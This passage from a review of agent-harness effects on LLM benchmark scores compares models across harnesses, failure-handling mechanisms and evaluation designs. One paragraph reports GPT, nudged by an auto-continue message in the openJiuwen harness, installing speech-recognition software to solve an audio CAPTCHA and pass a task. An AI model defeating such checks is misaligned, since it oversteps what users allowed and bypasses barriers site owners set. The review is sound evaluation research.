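| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 143 public runs | Variance of ability in log-odds | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, 642 tasks | Variance of single outcomes | 2.65% | 0.29% | 0.36% |
| The same, without tasks and trial variation | Variance that remains | 80% | 9% | 11% |

The first row applies the formula for scores to the grid behind the 7.8 ratio. That ratio includes the interaction in both the variance between harnesses and the variance between models. Without the interaction, it would be about 30. So different denominators explain why 2.65% and 81% can describe similar findings, but the gap between the first row and the others comes from which models and harnesses the researchers included.

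In *Does the Harness Matter?*, Huang and Sun (2026) found that the best and worst models on Agents' Last Exam were 18.0 points apart in one fixed harness, while changing the harness moved a given model by only 5 to 6 points. These ranges can't be converted into shares of variance, because a range tends to grow with the number of models or harnesses compared.

The rankings in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 study were mostly stable. Inkling came last in every harness, by at least 4.8 points. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.3 in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode but trailed it in pi by only four tasks out of 642.

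### Sixty-six configurations

The most detailed evidence of reversals among current models comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*. They ran five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks: 120 general terminal tasks from TUA-Bench, 99 professional tasks from a command-line version of Agents' Last Exam, and 63 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. They also ran Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex, which makes 66 configurations. These are the numbers of Terminal-Bench tasks solved, out of 63:

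| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | pi | openJiuwen | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | – |

Claude is 8 points ahead of GPT in OpenHands and 30 points behind it in pi, a difference of 38 points between the two gaps. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task and didn't measure rerun noise, but if 13% of outcomes changed between reruns, chance would typically move that difference by about six points. The choice of harness therefore affects the two models' scores differently.

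The evidence that Claude is better in OpenHands is much weaker than the evidence that GPT is better in pi. Claude leads by five tasks in OpenHands, and even if it had solved every task GPT solved plus five more, the p-value would be 0.06. GPT's lead in pi would be significant no matter how many tasks both models solved. The safest reading is that GPT is clearly better in pi and the two models are about equally good in OpenHands.

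The formula for scores, applied to the five models and four shared harnesses, attributes 88% of the variance to the model, 2% to the harness and 10% to their interaction. The model share is high mainly because Kimi and DeepSeek score far below the other three models in every harness. The order of those three still changes with the harness, and this grid includes a striking reversal among them. Someone choosing between the leading models therefore can't rely much on a high model share.

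#### What happened to the errors

To find out why the pairings differed, Li and colleagues examined ten pairs of attempts in which the same model worked on the same Terminal-Bench task, once in OpenHands and once in pi. They coded all 192 signs of failure that the agent could have acted on, and how it responded to each. In 180 cases the model started the response itself. The most common response was to diagnose the problem or make a targeted repair, which resolved 116 of 133 cases. Changing strategy worked in all 16 cases.

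The models could evidently repair errors when they learned about them. What differed was whether the harness told them in a usable form. Li and colleagues then looked for the same mechanisms in all the final attempts on the three benchmarks:

- OpenHands stops an attempt after several identical failing actions. This ended 55 attempts, and in 48 of them Kimi had kept sending an edit without the text to insert.
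- The shell in pi has no default time limit, and 34 attempts hung on a final command that never finished. GPT set its own limits on more than half of its shell calls, which may be one reason why it does well there.
- When a model's output hit the length limit, pi ended the attempt, whereas openJiuwen asked the model to continue. It did this in 100 attempts, and 48 of them went on to score above zero.

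In one task, Kimi had to move the text in an image to the left. In both pi and openJiuwen, it ran a script in the image editor GIMP but left out the command that closes the program, so GIMP waited for input indefinitely. In pi, the script returned nothing before the 40-minute deadline, and Kimi failed. In openJiuwen, the shell stopped the script after 300 seconds. Kimi identified the missing command from the timeout, found that the image was already finished, checked it and passed.

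An evaluator who saw only the attempt in pi might conclude that Kimi is bad at recovering from errors, although it never received one. The success was also partly luck, because the command that hung had already saved the image.

Ten pairs are too few to show how common each mechanism is. These findings also explain the results of Kimi and GPT better than those of Claude, which solved 17 fewer tasks in pi than in OpenHands. Some failures had little to do with harness design. In 25 of Kimi's 62 attempts at Terminal-Bench in pi, connection errors with the model's provider cut off a turn, and Li and colleagues scored those attempts as failures.

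#### Which pairings held

For four of the five models, the best harness changed from one benchmark to another. The exception was Kimi, which scored highest with openJiuwen on all three, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. But openJiuwen is a framework, not a finished coding agent, so Li and colleagues built an agent from its parts. On two of the benchmarks they also added a notice of the remaining time, which could account for some of the advantage.

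Models did not reliably score highest in their own developer's harness. Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two benchmarks, but GPT never scored highest in Codex. The margins were mostly under five points, so a rerun could change several of these results. Costs differed much more. On Terminal-Bench, GPT solved more tasks in pi, at $4.66 per attempt, than in DeepSeek Harness, at $19.94.

A harness can also raise a score by prompting behaviour that a user might not want. In one task, GPT reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out, and asked the user to complete it. In pi and DeepSeek Harness, the attempt ended with a score of zero. In openJiuwen, the harness automatically sent the model a message to continue, so GPT installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and passed the task.

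### Whether weaker models depend more on the harness

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. Models with higher scores tended to have average scores that varied less across harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. This gives some support to the idea that strong models can perform well in any harness, in which case rankings at the top would be stable.

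The extreme case was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. It often tried to read files with a tool that Goose didn't have, while other models used the shell. Without Qwen, the correlation was still −0.67. Some of this relationship is automatic, however, because failing badly in one harness both lowers a model's average and increases its variation across harnesses.

GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven harnesses, and five different models took second place across those six. The share of tasks on which Sol met every requirement varied by about nine points between harnesses, although its average score, which includes partial credit, varied little. Each combination of model and harness was run only once.

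Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive before collecting any data. The study ran five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each of 139 GAIA questions. One harness was a simple loop, one had separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing, and one wrote a full plan before acting. These are the gaps between the best and worst harness for the three Claude models:

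| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction held for the easier questions and failed for the harder ones, where the strongest Claude model had the largest gap. One possible reason is that Opus already answers most of the easier questions correctly in any harness, which leaves little room for a gap.

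The 28-point gap for Opus on the harder questions excludes attempts interrupted by a fault in Anthropic's web tool. If those attempts are counted as failures, the gap is 14 points. Excluding them is reasonable because the agent didn't cause the fault, but the interrupted attempts may have been on questions that were harder than average. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two harnesses, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor, so the way each harness organises the work may not explain the whole gap.

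*PolyWorkBench*, a set of 67 multilingual office tasks by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), shows that changing the harness can change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score of any model, 92.3 in Claude Code, but scored only 69.8 in Codex. GLM-5.1, a weaker model, scored between 78.1 and 79.0 in all four harnesses, so it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Codex. Each figure is the best of three runs, so a typical run would score lower.

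A model's overall strength is a poor guide to how much it depends on its harness. Specific habits seem to matter more, such as whether the model sets time limits on its commands or tries to call a tool named `read`. An evaluator can look for these habits in a few trajectories.

### Training a model inside one harness

Many of these habits presumably come from training. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), Kim, Choi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train open models on the household tasks of ALFWorld. The harnesses differed in the tools they offered, the descriptions of those tools and the extra information that came with each observation. Agents trained and tested in the same harness tended to do better when that harness gave more information.

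According to the summary by Li and colleagues, agents trained in a minimal harness performed much worse when tested with different tools. Training had apparently taught them more about using one particular set of tools than about using tools in general.

Li and colleagues also cite Polar, a system that trains models inside unmodified harnesses. The same model gained 22.6 points from training in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the harness made by the model's developer. The model probably already knew Qwen Code well, and its low score in Codex before training probably reflected, in part, unfamiliarity with Codex. If so, a ranking in one fixed harness partly measures how familiar each model is with that harness, and a developer could raise its model's rank by training for that harness without improving the model much elsewhere.

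For this reason, Ge and colleagues warn that simple addition may stop working as developers train more models together with specialised harnesses. Bulut's small share for pairings comes from leaderboards that go back to 2023, and it may not hold for models trained this way.

### Three designs for comparing models

#### One fixed harness

Running every model in the same harness shows which one does best in that harness. This is the cheapest design, and many leaderboards use it. WildClawBench, for example, ranks models in OpenClaw and publishes a separate comparison of harnesses.

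A fixed harness works well for comparing models that are far apart in ability, but much less well for close rivals. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Bulut estimated the ability of 25 models from their results in other harnesses, and these estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' ability in Terminus 2. But in the grid by Li and colleagues, Claude would rank first on a leaderboard that used only OpenHands and third on one that used only pi.

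#### A full grid

Running every model in every harness shows how much the ranking depends on the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes testing at least two models in at least two harnesses, with the same tasks, limits and grader throughout. It also recommends reporting the variance between models, the variance between harnesses and the number of ranking reversals between harnesses.

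That minimum should include reruns, because an evaluator with a single run in each cell can't tell an interaction from noise. Both appear as the part of the score that the model and harness effects don't explain. The main obstacle is cost. The final runs of the paper's grid cost about $216 in model fees, but a single cell can cost far more on harder tasks. Li and colleagues paid $20.28 per Terminal-Bench task to run Claude in pi, or nearly $1,300 for the 63 tasks.

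#### Each model in its best harness

This design shows what each model can achieve in a harness that suits it. On the Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT solved 38 in its best harness and Claude solved 36 in its best, a gap of about three points, compared with 30 points when both models used the pi harness.

Taking a model's best score across several harnesses also overstates its ability because the scores are noisy, especially if the model was tested with more harnesses than its rivals. On 63 tasks, the best of four equally good harnesses would score about three points above their true average. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another.

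Yao and colleagues compared using a separate harness for each model with using one shared harness for all. On new tasks, separate harnesses raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points but changed the average score by at most 0.14 points in either direction. Most of the apparent gain in average score from pairing each model with its own harness therefore didn't carry over to new tasks.

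#### The Harness Card and the buyer's objection

Whichever design an evaluator uses, readers need to know what the harness was. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a Harness Card with seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. For the full harness in its experiment, the card lists settings including a limit of 50 steps, a context of 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, up to three retries and a check of the agent's output.

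A card doesn't make two scores comparable. If two agents differ in both model and harness, their cards list what might explain the difference in their scores, but not how much the model and the harness each contributed. Only a comparison that holds one of them fixed can measure that.

One objection to separating the model from the harness is that users never run one without the other. Someone who pays for Claude Code gets both, and what matters is how well they work together. The paper accepts that people use agents this way, but argues that a score can't be used to rank models if it depends partly on the harness.

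The reply is right about leaderboards that list only model names, and the objection is right about finished products. A company that builds its own harness can't tell which model will work best in its software from either a ranking in someone else's harness or a product's score. For closely matched models, it will probably have to run that comparison itself.
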